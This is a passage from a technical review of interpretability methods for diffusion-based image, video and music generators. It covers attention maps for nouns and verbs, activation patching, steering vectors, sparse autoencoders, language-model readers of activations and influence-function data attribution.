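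Verbs raise a separate problem. A person can outline a dog in one frame, but "jumps" describes a change between frames, and a still of a dog in mid-air could equally show it falling. A map for "jumps" could reasonably cover the legs or the whole animal, and start at the crouch or at take-off, so anyone testing such maps first has to decide which regions and frames count as correct.

### Billions of weights for one word

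The larger version of CogVideoX has 5 billion parameters and 42 layers, each with 48 attention heads. Over 50 denoising steps, it computes 42 × 48 × 50 = 100,800 maps for every prompt token. For a 49-frame clip, each map has 13 × 30 × 45 = 17,550 values, one for each position in the latent. The table gives the size of the record at two bytes per value, counting only the pass with the prompt.

| What one keeps | Values | Size |
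|---|---|---|
| One token, every head, layer and step | 1.77 billion | 3.5 GB |
| Six tokens, every head, layer and step | 10.6 billion | 21 GB |
| Attention between all pairs of video positions | 31 trillion | 62 TB |
| One token, averaged over heads, layers and steps | 17,550 | 35 KB |

Researchers can save every map for a few chosen words, as Cole and Grierson did for the smaller version of Wan. They picked the words before generation and saved 93,840 map videos from eight runs. That number fits 16 combinations of word and run, each with 5,400 maps from single heads, 450 averages over the heads of a layer, and 15 averages over a whole step. That is too many to watch, so in practice people look at the averages.

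Averaging over heads can hide motion, though. Suppose that five of 48 heads give "jumps" a weight of 0.5 on the dog while it is in the air and 0 otherwise, and that the other 43 always give it 0.2. The average is then 0.23 during the jump and 0.18 at other times, a difference of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 in the five heads. For this reason, some recent methods select heads before they average. *MotionEnhancer* (2026), which uses a video generator to teach motion to a vision-language model, selects motion-sensitive heads and motion-related words in CogVideoX. It also runs only five denoising steps, which further reduces the attention data it records.

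### Maps within a frame and between frames

*MotionMatcher* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of attention map to copy the motion of a reference video into a new scene. It uses Zeroscope, an older type of video model with separate temporal layers inside an image U-Net. Zeroscope's cross-attention works much as in an image model, except that the queries come from every frame, so the column for "car" gives one heat map per frame. *MotionMatcher* uses these columns to record camera framing, meaning where things are and how large they appear.

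A wheel that spins in place never changes its outline, so its cross-attention maps may stay the same throughout. To capture such movement, they add temporal self-attention, in which each spatial position $(i,j)$ compares its own contents across the frames:

$$(M_{\mathrm{TSA}})_{i,j}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q(\Phi_{i,j})\,K(\Phi_{i,j})^{T}}{\sqrt D}\right).$$

$\Phi_{i,j}$ stands for the network's internal values at that position in every frame, and $D$ for the number of entries in each vector. For a three-frame clip, this gives a 3 × 3 table at each position. At a patch of still sky, the row for frame 1 might be (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). If a bird crosses the patch in frame 2, the row might become (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), where the low middle value reflects the change. In Wu and colleagues' example, the low values fall where two frames differ most.

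They then trained Zeroscope to reproduce the maps of a reference clip and used 42 pairs of a video and a new prompt to test which kind of map mattered. Motion discrepancy measures how far the paths of tracked points in the new video are from those in the reference. The text score uses CLIP to measure how well the frames match the new prompt.

| Maps used in training | Motion discrepancy (lower is better) | Text score (higher is better) |
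|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0330 | 30.43 |
| Temporal self-attention only | 0.0360 | 30.08 |
| Cross-attention only | 0.0693 | 30.67 |

Leaving out temporal self-attention doubled the discrepancy, while leaving out cross-attention raised it by only 9%. So in this model, temporal self-attention is the more useful record of motion. But both axes of a temporal self-attention table are frames, so no column corresponds to a prompt word such as "jumps". The table can show that something changed at a position, but not which word, if any, was responsible.

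### Following a point without a word

CogVideoX and Wan have no separate temporal layers, so information about movement has to come from the part of the attention table that links different frames. Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, use this part to track points. They take the query at a point in the first latent frame, such as the tip of the dog's ear, compare it with the keys at all positions in a later latent frame, and choose the best match. Repeating this for each latent frame gives the point's path, and linear interpolation fills in its position in the frames between.

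The test used 100 videos made by the smaller CogVideoX model, half with moving objects and half with a moving camera. An existing point tracker supplied the reference paths, so the test treats any tracker errors as correct. Queries and keys matched points better than the layers' output features did. Each pairing of one of the 30 layers with one of the 50 denoising steps was ranked by both the accuracy of its matches and the strength of the attention behind them. The 20 best pairings all used the same layer. The matches improved over most of the denoising steps and got slightly worse near the end.

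Other researchers have used the same kind of attention to track points and transfer motion between videos. *Denoise to Track* (2025) tracks points with only the most effective head of a video transformer. *Video Motion Transfer with Diffusion Transformers* (Pondaven et al., 2025) extracts a motion signal for each patch and uses it to guide a new video. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) separates heads that mostly compare patches within a frame from heads that compare frames, and finds that the second group follows a reference motion more closely. In the examples shown in *Probing and Leveraging Video Diffusion Transformer Features for Robust Point Tracking* (2025), CogVideoX matches points more sharply than DINOv3, a vision network trained on images.

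These methods locate motion well, but they don't attribute it to words in the prompt. One could use an attribution map for "dog" to find the dog in the first frame, then track its points through the clip. This would show the dog's path, but not whether a word in the prompt caused the movement.

### Nouns

The first evidence that a noun's attention map follows its object through a video came from examples. In Cole and Grierson's clips, the map for "cat" covered the cat, and the map for "car" followed a car throughout the clip. When a cat played with a ball, the maps for "cat" and "ball" often covered both. Cole and Grierson suggest that attention captures the relation between the two, but overlap alone is weak evidence, since Tang and colleagues found that even unrelated words in an image prompt have overlapping maps.

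They also noticed that the strength of a map often pulsed over time while its location stayed correct. They list several possible causes, including the temporal compression and extraction artifacts. The softmax may also contribute, since the map for "car" dims whenever another token gains weight at the same position, even if the car hasn't changed. A dip in the strength of a word's map therefore doesn't show that the word mattered less at that moment.

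Jun and colleagues added noise to real videos, passed them through CogVideoX, and looked for the position that best matched an object's name. They tested two objects per video, one near the center and one near the edge, and this position fell inside the object's outline about 95% of the time. Finding an object's full outline was much harder. On VSPW, a collection of 343 labeled videos with 124 object classes, the mIoU was 16.8 for cross-attention, 25.0 for ConceptAttention (which compares the outputs of extra concept words with those of the video positions) and 28.9 for their own method, GramCol.

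ConceptAttention scored 51.4 on photographs with several objects, but that test used another model and far fewer classes, so the gap doesn't show that nouns localize worse in video. Jun and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by listing scores on the same videos for two segmentation methods, each with one version built on the image model Stable Diffusion 2.1 and one built on Stable Video Diffusion. The first method scored 43.4 with the image model and 39.7 with the video model, and the second scored 60.6 and 53.2. Neither method starts from words, so the scores reflect the models' internal features rather than attribution, but they give no sign that training on video makes objects easier to outline.

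A method that scores well on single frames can still be inconsistent from one frame to the next. GramCol's outlines were more accurate than ConceptAttention's, but GramCol scored lower (75.2 against 80.4) on a measure of whether labels stay the same across eight neighboring frames.

### Verbs

Cole and Grierson found that attention for "kiss" concentrated around lips and faces, though less precisely than it did for objects, while the map for "romantic" spread over the whole scene. They tested one such prompt with two seeds.

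Jun and colleagues built their main method, IMAP, for motion words. For a word such as "walking", each attention head first selects, in every frame, the video position whose query best matches the word's key. IMAP then compares the attention output $h_s$ at that position with the output $h_j$ at every other position:

$$G_j=h_s\cdot h_j.$$

If the selected position has the output (2, 1), another patch of the walker with (1.8, 1.1) scores 4.7, and a patch of grass with (0, 1) scores 1. The word only determines the selected position, and the map shows which other positions resemble it. This procedure is called GramCol when it uses all heads. It doesn't need the list of competing concepts that ConceptAttention uses, where adding "leg" can weaken the map for "walking".

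For motion words, IMAP keeps only five of the 48 heads in each layer, choosing those whose outputs differ most between frames relative to the variation within each frame. A head that encoded only the frame number would also pass this test, even in a video without movement. But the criterion seems relevant, because it correlated at 0.60 with map quality across 1,500 randomly chosen maps. IMAP selects the heads while the model runs, so it doesn't have to store the rejected heads' maps. The selection added less than a tenth of a second at the one denoising step that was timed.

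The maps were tested on 504 real clips, filmed with a stationary camera, and 150 motion words. OpenAI's o3-pro, a language model that accepts images, compared 12 frames of each clip with their maps and rated the maps from 1 to 5 on five criteria. These ratings were then rescaled to 0 to 1. Spatial localization measures whether the map marks the parts that move, and temporal localization measures whether it switches on while they move and off when they stop.

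| Method | Model | Spatial | Temporal | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | VideoCrafter2 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Cross-attention | CogVideoX-5B | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| ConceptAttention | CogVideoX-5B | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| IMAP | CogVideoX-5B | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Cross-attention | HunyuanVideo | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| ConceptAttention | HunyuanVideo | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
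| IMAP | HunyuanVideo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Cross-attention | Wan 2.1, 1.3B | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| IMAP | Wan 2.1, 1.3B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Cross-attention | Wan 2.1, 14B | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| IMAP | Wan 2.1, 14B | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

IMAP clearly scores highest in CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo. In the smaller Wan model, which Cole and Grierson studied, it does no better on average than plain cross-attention. In every row, the maps are better at showing where a motion happens than when. DAAM worked reasonably well for verbs in still images, but its temporal score here is close to the bottom of the scale.

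The temporal scores are also the least certain. Jun and colleagues compared o3-pro's ratings with those of five people on 102 of the maps. The correlation was 0.75 for the average of all five criteria but only 0.44 for temporal localization, the criterion that matters most for a verb. When people chose between an IMAP map and a ConceptAttention map, their choices matched o3-pro's in 88% of cases, so the overall ranking is probably right.

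The number of heads makes a surprising difference. With five heads per layer, the average score in CogVideoX was 0.62. With three it was 0.49, with ten it was again 0.49, and with all 48 it was 0.46. Jun and colleagues explain that too few heads leave out information and too many dilute it, which would predict a peak somewhere. It doesn't obviously predict such a narrow one. Most of IMAP's lead over ConceptAttention depends on this setting, and a test on new clips would show whether five is really special. (On 225 further clips with a moving camera, IMAP scored 0.50 and ConceptAttention 0.35, which is some reassurance.)

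Verbs seem to localize less well than nouns, but the evidence is a few examples and the low temporal scores. No test compares them on the same scale, since the noun scores measure overlap with outlines and the verb scores come from ratings.

In some models, a single word cannot be followed at all. SANA-Video passes the prompt through a language model before the generator, along with instructions for improving the prompt. Jun and colleagues could not determine which of the resulting vectors belonged to which word of the prompt, so they could not apply IMAP or ordinary cross-attention maps to single words.

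### Does the map show what set the car moving?

In Cole and Grierson's clip, generated from a prompt about driving fast through mountains, the map for "car" followed the car. It would presumably have done the same if the movement had come from the seed or from the model's tendency to show cars in motion. As in image models, a high weight may only reflect that the car is already there, so the map moves whenever the car does.

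Verb maps have a similar weakness. In one of Jun and colleagues' failure cases, the model never generated the requested motion, but IMAP still highlighted the object that would have performed it. In another, someone off-screen threw a ball, and the map marked the fox that caught it. IMAP apparently finds things that could carry out an action, which in most real clips are the things that do carry it out. The benchmark is a weak test of this difference, because Jun and colleagues took the motion words from descriptions of the clips and dropped clips without motion.

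The choice of denoising steps also favors recognizing what is in the video over finding what the text caused. Jun and colleagues discard the early steps, where maps are blurred and sometimes show watermark-like patterns absent from the video. But Cole and Grierson could already make out the final composition in a map from step 2 of 15, when the video itself still looked like noise. As with images, these early maps may be better evidence than later ones of what the text contributed.

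In *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, Liu and Zhang (2026) changed the text instead of reading a map. They took prompts like "A person kicks another person" and set only the verb's vectors to zero in all 30 cross-attention layers of the smaller Wan model. They measured the result with X-CLIP, a version of CLIP for video that gives a higher score when the motion is present. The table shows how far the score fell.

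| Verb | Fall in motion score |
|---|---|
| push | 1.53 |
| bite | 1.07 |
| kick | 0.72 |
| headbutt | 0.56 |
| slap | 0.42 |
| punch | −0.10 |

The average fall was 0.70, so the verb's vectors affect the motion. Blocking "punch" had no such effect, perhaps because the text encoder had already mixed the verb into the vectors of other words. Liu and Zhang raise this possibility when they discuss their erasure method. If that happened, a map for "punch" would miss most of the word's effect.

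Chance is another possible reason. Liu and Zhang's erasure method changed the score for "punch" by −0.08 in one of their comparisons and by 3.81 in another. The prompts or seeds may have differed, but a measure that can vary this much is weak evidence about any single verb.

They also disabled the encoding that marks which frame each position belongs to. The videos became almost static, losing both the action and the camera movement. This result, judged by eye, suggests that every motion depends on a part of the model that no word's attention map represents, although that part probably doesn't distinguish a kick from a push.

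The erasure method itself provides a map that doesn't use attention weights. At each step $t$, Liu and Zhang compute the network's prediction once with the full prompt $c$ and once with a prompt $\tilde c$ in which an average vector replaces the verb's. The length of the difference at each position is the influence map:

$$d_t=v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v_\theta(x_t,t,\tilde c),\qquad I_t(j)=\|d_t(j)\|.$$

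This map is close to the squared-difference map of Kong and colleagues, taken at one noise level. In the example for "kicking", it is strongest on the body and on whatever the body touches. To erase the motion, Liu and Zhang scale the map to a maximum of 1, multiply $d_t$ by it, and subtract five times the result from the prediction. They compared this method with several variants on five motions.

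| What they subtracted | Fall in motion score |
|---|---|
| The verb's difference, weighted by the map | 1.84 |
| The verb's difference, the same weight everywhere | 1.97 |
| A random direction of the same size | 1.19 |

The random direction achieved about 65% of the effect, so much of the fall comes from disturbing the generation at all, not from removing the verb's contribution. Any experiment that blocks a word and finds less motion needs this kind of control, which the zeroing test above lacks. Using the map did not measurably improve suppression, although Liu and Zhang saw more background artifacts without it.

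The effect was weaker and less consistent with joint attention. In the smaller CogVideoX model, the average motion score over 20 verbs fell from 0.90 to 0.61, but the score rose for six of the verbs, including "shoot" and "headbutt".

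## Which internal parts of the model carry a concept?

When Liu and Zhang blanked out a verb in all 30 cross-attention layers of a video model at once, the motion usually weakened. That experiment cannot show whether every layer mattered or only two or three. To locate a concept more precisely, researchers mostly use activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model to another. Huang's study patched positions in a sequence of image tokens, while the studies below patch layers or single components.

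### Turning a guitar piece into a piano piece

Activation patching comes from research on language models. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who studied how GPT models recall facts. For example, one could run a language model on "The Colosseum is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in", copy one layer's values from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris.

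For a music generator and the prompts "a piano piece" and "a guitar piece", the procedure is as follows.

1. Generate a clip from "a piano piece". Save the keys and values that every cross-attention layer computes from the prompt, at every denoising step.
2. Generate a clip from "a guitar piece", starting from the same noise, and change nothing.
3. Generate the guitar piece again, but in one layer replace the keys and values with the saved ones. That layer now receives "piano" while all the others receive "guitar".
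4. Measure how much each of the three clips sounds like a piano. Repeat with other layers, prompts and seeds.

Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, convert these measurements into an impact score for layer $l$ and concept $c$:

$$I(l,c)=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{guitar}}}{s_{\text{piano}}-s_{\text{guitar}}}.$$

Each $s$ is the similarity between a clip and the word "piano", according to a model that compares sound with text. If the guitar clip scores 0.20, the piano clip 0.60 and the patched clip 0.40, the layer's impact is 0.5. (The paper states that this always lies between 0 and 1, but a patched clip could score below the guitar clip or above the piano clip.)

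You can also patch in the other direction, by removing "piano" from one layer of the piano run. The two directions can give different results because layers, like words in a prompt, can be redundant or work only in combination. If either of two layers is enough to produce a piano, inserting "piano" into one has an impact of 1, while removing it from one changes nothing. If the model needs the word in both layers, inserting it into one does nothing, while removing it from one eliminates the piano.

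### Lettering, styles and characters in images

Samyadeep Basu and colleagues applied the idea, under the name causal tracing, to Stable Diffusion in 2023 to find where the model stores styles, objects and facts. They later fed a different prompt to selected cross-attention layers and found that only certain layers controlled a given object or style. This method works in a U-Net but not with joint attention, where the text vectors change from layer to layer. Staniszewski and colleagues therefore run the second prompt through the whole model and copy the text keys and values it produces.

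They looked for the layers that control the lettering in a picture. Their prompts asked for, say, a sign with a particular word on it, and the second prompt differed only in that word. Patching one layer at a time, they found that three of the 70 layers in Stable Diffusion XL changed the lettering, as did one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3. These layers' attention parameters make up less than 1% of each model. The table shows how well the lettering, as read by a text-recognition program, matched each prompt's word before and after they patched these layers.

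| Model | Old word, before | Old word, after | New word, before | New word, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.354 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.324 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.554 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 0.475 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.544 | 0.266 | 0.231 | 0.333 |

Even a word that isn't in the picture scores above 0.2, because different words share letters. In DeepFloyd IF, patching one layer raises the new word's score about three quarters of the way from that baseline to the old word's original score. In Stable Diffusion 3, the score rises only a third of the way. The patch there disrupts the old word more effectively than it produces the new one, perhaps because the other 23 layers still carry the old prompt. The claim that so few parameters determine the lettering is therefore least well supported for Stable Diffusion 3, the only joint-attention model tested.

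The layers seem to be specific to lettering. When the second prompt also described a different scene, the new word appeared in the picture but the original scene stayed. In Stable Diffusion XL, the picture's similarity to the original scene description fell from 0.727 to 0.724.

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, covered a wider range of concepts: artistic styles, celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. They studied three diffusion transformers, PixArt-α with 28 blocks, FLUX with 57 and SANA with 10. (A block is a transformer layer with its attention and feed-forward parts.) They did not patch the blocks one by one. They first ranked them by how much a concept's tokens contribute to the image positions:

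$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\|\sum_{h}\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\Big\|_2.$$

Here $\mathrm{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from image position $i$ to text token $j$ in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that maps the head's output back into the residual stream. Unlike DAAM's sum of attention weights, this measure also depends on the size of the value vectors.

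They averaged the measure over image positions, prompts and seeds, picked the $K$ blocks with the highest averages, and tested them by removing the concept from the prompt those blocks received. For "the Batman walking through a desert", the selected blocks received "a character walking through a desert" while the rest kept the original prompt.

The number of blocks needed depended on both the model and the concept. SANA concentrated most concepts in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. In FLUX, two blocks were enough to weaken copyrighted characters noticeably, but animals were harder to remove. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to make about 80% of the artists' styles unrecognizable, but Van Gogh's took about twelve. Zarei and colleagues suggest that abstract styles need fewer blocks than detailed ones. They got this pattern by showing GPT-4o the lists of artists,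 so it is a hypothesis at best.

To check the ranking, they also tried every window of six neighboring blocks in PixArt-α. The best window lowered a style-similarity score from 0.848 to 0.767, and the six blocks chosen by contribution lowered it to 0.778. Choosing by contribution therefore achieved 86% of the best window's drop with about a 28th of the computation. They don't report the average score across windows, so it is unclear how much of either drop any six blocks would have caused.

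### A few layers for many musical concepts

For music, Staniszewski and colleagues patched AudioLDM 2, Stable Audio Open and Ace-Step, a newer open music generator built as a diffusion transformer. They tested vocal gender, tempo, mood, and several instruments and genres. For each concept, they took up to 256 captions of real music, swapped the relevant words, such as "violin" for "trumpet" or "joyful" for "sorrowful", and used eight seeds per prompt. They then averaged each layer's impact over all concepts and kept the layers with an average of at least 0.10.

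| Model | Cross-attention layers | Layers above 0.10 | Average impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM 2 | 64 | 45, 46, 51 | 0.33, 0.15, 0.36 |
| Stable Audio Open | 24 | 12, 13, 14 | 0.22, 0.51, 0.12 |
| Ace-Step | 24 | 7, 8 | 0.29, 0.49 |

In AudioLDM 2, layers 45 to 51 are all treated as functional, although only three of the seven reach the threshold. In Ace-Step, 34 prompt pairs per concept were enough to recover the same two layers every time. That still requires generating 70,720 clips, which takes about 33 hours on one GPU.

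They call this a semantic bottleneck because the same few layers control singers, tempo and genre, and they contrast it with image models, where different concepts depend on different layers. Averaging across concepts favors this finding, since a layer with an impact of 0.5 on one concept out of ten and none on the others would average 0.05 and drop out. But the scores for single concepts also concentrate in the same layers, so the averaging didn't create the pattern. The contrast with image models may be less sharp, because Zarei and colleagues found some blocks in PixArt-α that ranked high for many concepts.

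The next experiment tested whether these layers are also good places to change the music. To steer toward "piano", Staniszewski and colleagues ran Ace-Step on pairs of prompts with and without "with piano", recorded the output of the cross-attention layers, and took the average difference as a steering vector $v$. During a new generation they added it to the layer's output $h$:

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

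A larger $\alpha$ should give more piano, and a negative one less.

A method can always add more piano by replacing the piece with a different one, so they measured two things at each steering strength. Alignment is the gain in similarity to a description such as "a piano song", and preservation reflects how close the clip still sounds to the unsteered version. They plotted one against the other and used the area under the curve as the score, so a method does well only if it adds piano while preserving the rest of the clip. The table gives the average score over nine concepts, using a sound-and-text model called MuQ to measure alignment.

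| Method | All layers | Layers 7 and 8 only |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.075 | 0.104 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | – | 0.118 |
| Concept Sliders (trained changes to the weights) | 0.086 | about 0.068 |
| New prompt partway through generation | 0.084 | about 0.068 |

Steering with the average difference works better in two layers than in all 24, though the gain of 0.029 is not much larger than the paper's uncertainties for the two scores, 0.016 and 0.019. When listeners directly compared how well the edits blended in, 47% preferred the two-layer version and 15% the 24-layer version, with the rest tied.

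Stronger evidence came from steering every layer except the selected ones, which in Ace-Step means 22 of 24 layers. This produced little or none of the intended change in all three models, and for female vocals the change went in the wrong direction.

### Where a word enters and where the knowledge is

Patching the keys and values shows where information from the prompt enters the generation, but not where the model stores its knowledge of how a piano sounds. Swapping the input to layer 8 of Ace-Step would change the instrument whether that layer contains the knowledge or only passes on a signal that later layers turn into the piano's sound. Staniszewski and colleagues also patched only cross-attention, so their result for tempo does not cover self-attention, which preserved the beat in Yang and colleagues' editing experiments.

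Retraining gives somewhat more direct evidence of where a concept is stored. Zarei and colleagues removed an artist's style from PixArt-α by training only five of its 28 blocks. This worked about as well as training the whole model and did less damage to other styles. But they didn't test a different set of five blocks, so the damage may have been smaller simply because they trained fewer weights.

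In music, by contrast, Concept Sliders, which learn small changes to the weights, lost about a fifth of their score when training was confined to the layers that patching had selected. If those layers held the knowledge, this restriction should have lowered the score only slightly. Staniszewski and colleagues think the sliders add new mechanisms to the model instead of using the existing ones. They may be right, but then patching can identify layers that are good for steering activations but not for editing weights.

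### Depth in a video model's text encoder

The clearest localization result for video concerns the text encoder. In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) tried to stop Wan 2.2 and CogVideoX from showing particular things, such as a parachute, by changing activations at one layer of the encoder. Each concept had its own best depth, and a larger share of frames still showed the target when they changed a shallower or deeper layer. They argue that at the best depth, activations for prompts with the concept separate most clearly from activations for related prompts without it.

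They present this as a property of text-to-video models, but the layers belong to T5, the frozen encoder that processes the prompt before video generation begins. The finding shows that concepts separate at different depths of the encoder. It does not show which layers of the video transformer draw the parachute or make it drift. It still matters for prompt attribution because Kaplan and colleagues showed how much the encoder mixes words, and the depth at which one removes a word may determine how much of its meaning has already reached its neighbors.

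The full method learns which layer to use for each concept. For "french horn" in Wan 2.2, it cut the share of frames showing the instrument from 70.4% to 7.8%, compared with 26.8% for the best earlier method. The methods differ in more than the choice of layer, so this result is weaker evidence for localization than the comparison across depths.

### Sparse autoencoders

Layers are coarse units, and a single layer handles thousands of concepts. The individual numbers inside it are no easier to interpret, since each one usually takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these internal values as a few active features from a large learned set. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes

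$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}f,$$

and training minimizes

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|f\|_1.$$

The list $f$ is much longer than $h$, and each entry measures how strongly one feature is active. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction in activation space. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in reconstructing $h$ from the features. The second term, the sum of all feature values, discourages using many features at once.

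Suppose $h=(3,1)$, where the first direction stands for piano and the second for slow tempo. Two features along these directions rebuild $h$ with values 3 and 1, for a total penalty of 4. A single feature along (0.95, 0.32) also rebuilds it, with a value and penalty of 3.16. If most piano pieces in the training data are slow, training will tend to favor the single feature, which represents "slow piano".

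Staniszewski and colleagues trained such an autoencoder on the cross-attention outputs of Ace-Step, using a variant that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. To find the features for "piano", they compared activations from prompts like "a jazz piece, with piano" and "a jazz piece", and scored each feature by how typical it was of the first set and how rare in the second. They then summed the decoder directions of the best features to get a steering vector. Applying this vector amounts to switching the features on by hand, so if they are labelled correctly, the output should contain a piano.

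For steering toward one concept, the sparse features have no clear advantage over the plain average difference, a much simpler method. They have the highest score in the table above, 0.118 against 0.104, but the uncertainty is 0.019 for each. Listeners slightly preferred the average difference for how well the edit blended in (3.32 against 3.22 out of 5). The sparse features did best in five of nine tests that combined two or three concepts, such as piano and violin.

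Steering is also a weak test of whether a feature's name is accurate. Switching on the "slow piano" feature would add a piano, so a sound-and-text model would score the clip as a match for "a piano song" even though the tempo had also slowed. The preservation score might reflect the slower tempo, but only as part of a general difference from the original clip. The prompts used for naming can also miss such errors. A feature that responded to any named instrument would separate "a jazz piece, with piano" from "a jazz piece" just as a piano feature would, and telling the two apart would require a prompt such as "a jazz piece, with violin".

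Researchers had already used sparse autoencoders on image models. Surkov and colleagues found meaningful features in a diffusion model, and Cywiński and Deja switched features off to make a model unlearn a concept.

Xie and colleagues also suppress features, in their case in the text encoder of a video model. They judge how specific feature $i$ is to a concept from its activation $f_{neg}^{(i)}$ on prompts that lack it:

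$$m_{spec}^{(i)}=1-\frac{f_{neg}^{(i)}}{\max_k f_{neg}^{(k)}}.$$

If three features have activations of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 on the prompts without the concept, their specificity is 0, 0.8 and 1. Any feature that is inactive on those prompts gets the full score. If the prompts with a French horn mention an orchestra and the others don't, a feature for "orchestra" counts as fully specific to the horn. Subtracting it could well remove the horn from the video, and the erasure would look successful. Using closely related prompts as the negative set, as Xie and colleagues intend, reduces this risk, but the risk still depends on which prompts are chosen.

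Denoising adds a complication that language models don't have, because the network's activations come from near-noise at early steps and from an almost finished clip at late steps. A feature named from its behavior at step 20 may need another name at step 5. For this reason, Staniszewski and colleagues built separate steering vectors for each step. T5 encodes the prompt only once, so its features stay the same throughout the generation.

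### Asking a language model what the activations contain

Patching a concept or looking up a feature requires choosing it in advance. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* allows open-ended questions instead. The study trains a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about the final picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through generation. A small convolutional network condenses the 1,024 image positions into 64 vectors, which replace 64 placeholder tokens in front of the question. Training used about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 generated images. Separate versions of the system cover steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, and each performs worse at steps far from its own, which is another sign that the activations change form during generation.

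The reader may invent answers, because a language model can answer many questions about pictures by guessing what is usual. The study therefore filtered out test questions that were easy to guess and compared the reader with versions that received no activations or the activations of a different image. It also gave a separate vision-language model the blurry picture decoded at step 6. GPT-5.6 Luna had written the training answers and might favor their wording, so Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the answers in a second round. These are the percentages of answers that Gemini judged correct at step 6.

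| What the model received | Details stated in the prompt | Details the prompt left open |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Activations of another image | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Picture decoded at step 6 | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| The right activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

The reader clearly gets information from the activations, including details that the decoded picture doesn't yet show. But a third of its answers about details the prompt leaves open are wrong, and guessing would get more than a third right, so a single fluent answer is poor evidence. The reader had little training in declining to answer, because the developers discarded answers such as "unknown" and only 3% of the images came with a question about something absent. For details in the prompt, giving the prompt to a language model was much more accurate, at 80% to 90%. The two judges agreed on over 90% of the reader's answers,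 but no people checked them.

The reader answers questions about layout, lighting and camera angle almost as well at step 6 as at step 21, while its answers about textures, clothing and colors improve a good deal. This fits the evidence from attention maps that the layout forms early. According to the study, though, a wrong answer at step 6 may mean either that the information isn't there yet or that the reader can't extract it.

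Patching offers a check that doesn't rely on the reader's answers being true. Gradients from the reader's answer rank the model's components by how much they seem to matter for an attribute, such as whether a picture looks like a photograph or an oil painting. The study used this ranking to choose which components' outputs to copy between the runs of two images. Copying the outputs of four components switched the attribute in 56% of cases, and copying 32 switched it in 86%. Copying the outputs of randomly chosen components switched it in 8% to 13%. The highest-ranked components often included feed-forward layers in the first blocks, which can't be found by patching text keys and values.

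Some of these components matter for almost any picture rather than for the attribute in particular. To distinguish them from attribute-specific components, the study trained small weight changes in eight components at a time, aiming for results such as a blue door or a grayscale image. Averaged over four such targets, changing the eight components ranked highest for the attribute produced the intended result in 34% of images, compared with 17% for the eight ranked highest for a different attribute, the main subject, and 8% for eight random components.

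## Which training examples shaped an output?

Activation patching can locate the layers where "piano" enters a music generator, but it doesn't identify the recordings from which the model learned what a piano sounds like. Training-data attribution tries to identify which recordings mattered most for a given output. This matters to artists who want credit or payment, and to developers choosing what to train on.

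### Training again without one example

Suppose an image model responds to "a dog barks while rain falls" with a golden retriever on wet pavement. The direct way to learn what one training photograph contributed is to remove it, train the model again from scratch, and compare. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, write this leave-one-out effect of example $i$ as

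$$\Delta_i=V(x;\theta_{D\setminus i})-V(x;\theta_D).$$

The training set is $D$, the parameters learned from it are $\theta_D$, and $D\setminus i$ is the training set without example $i$. $V$ is the number to explain, such as the model's error on the generated picture $x$. If example $i$ is a photograph, and the error is 0.300 when the model is trained with it and 0.302 when it is trained without it, the photograph's effect is 0.002.

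For a training set of 100,000 pictures, retraining without each picture in turn takes another 100,000 training runs, and many of the results would be impossible to interpret. Training involves random draws, so two models trained on identical data differ slightly, and removing one photograph may well change the model less than that. Removing larger groups makes the effects easier to detect, but Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) note in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* that methods based on retraining still need thousands or tens of thousands of models.

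### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $N$ examples.

1. At that minimum, the gradients of the individual losses cancel out. Each example pulls the parameters in some direction, and the pulls add up to zero.
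2. Removing example $i$ takes away its pull, $g_i/N$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of its loss. The parameters now have to move to a new balance.
3. How far they move depends on how sharply the loss curves. The Hessian $H$, a table of second derivatives, describes this curvature, and the shift is approximately $\Delta\theta=\frac1N H^{-1}g_i$.
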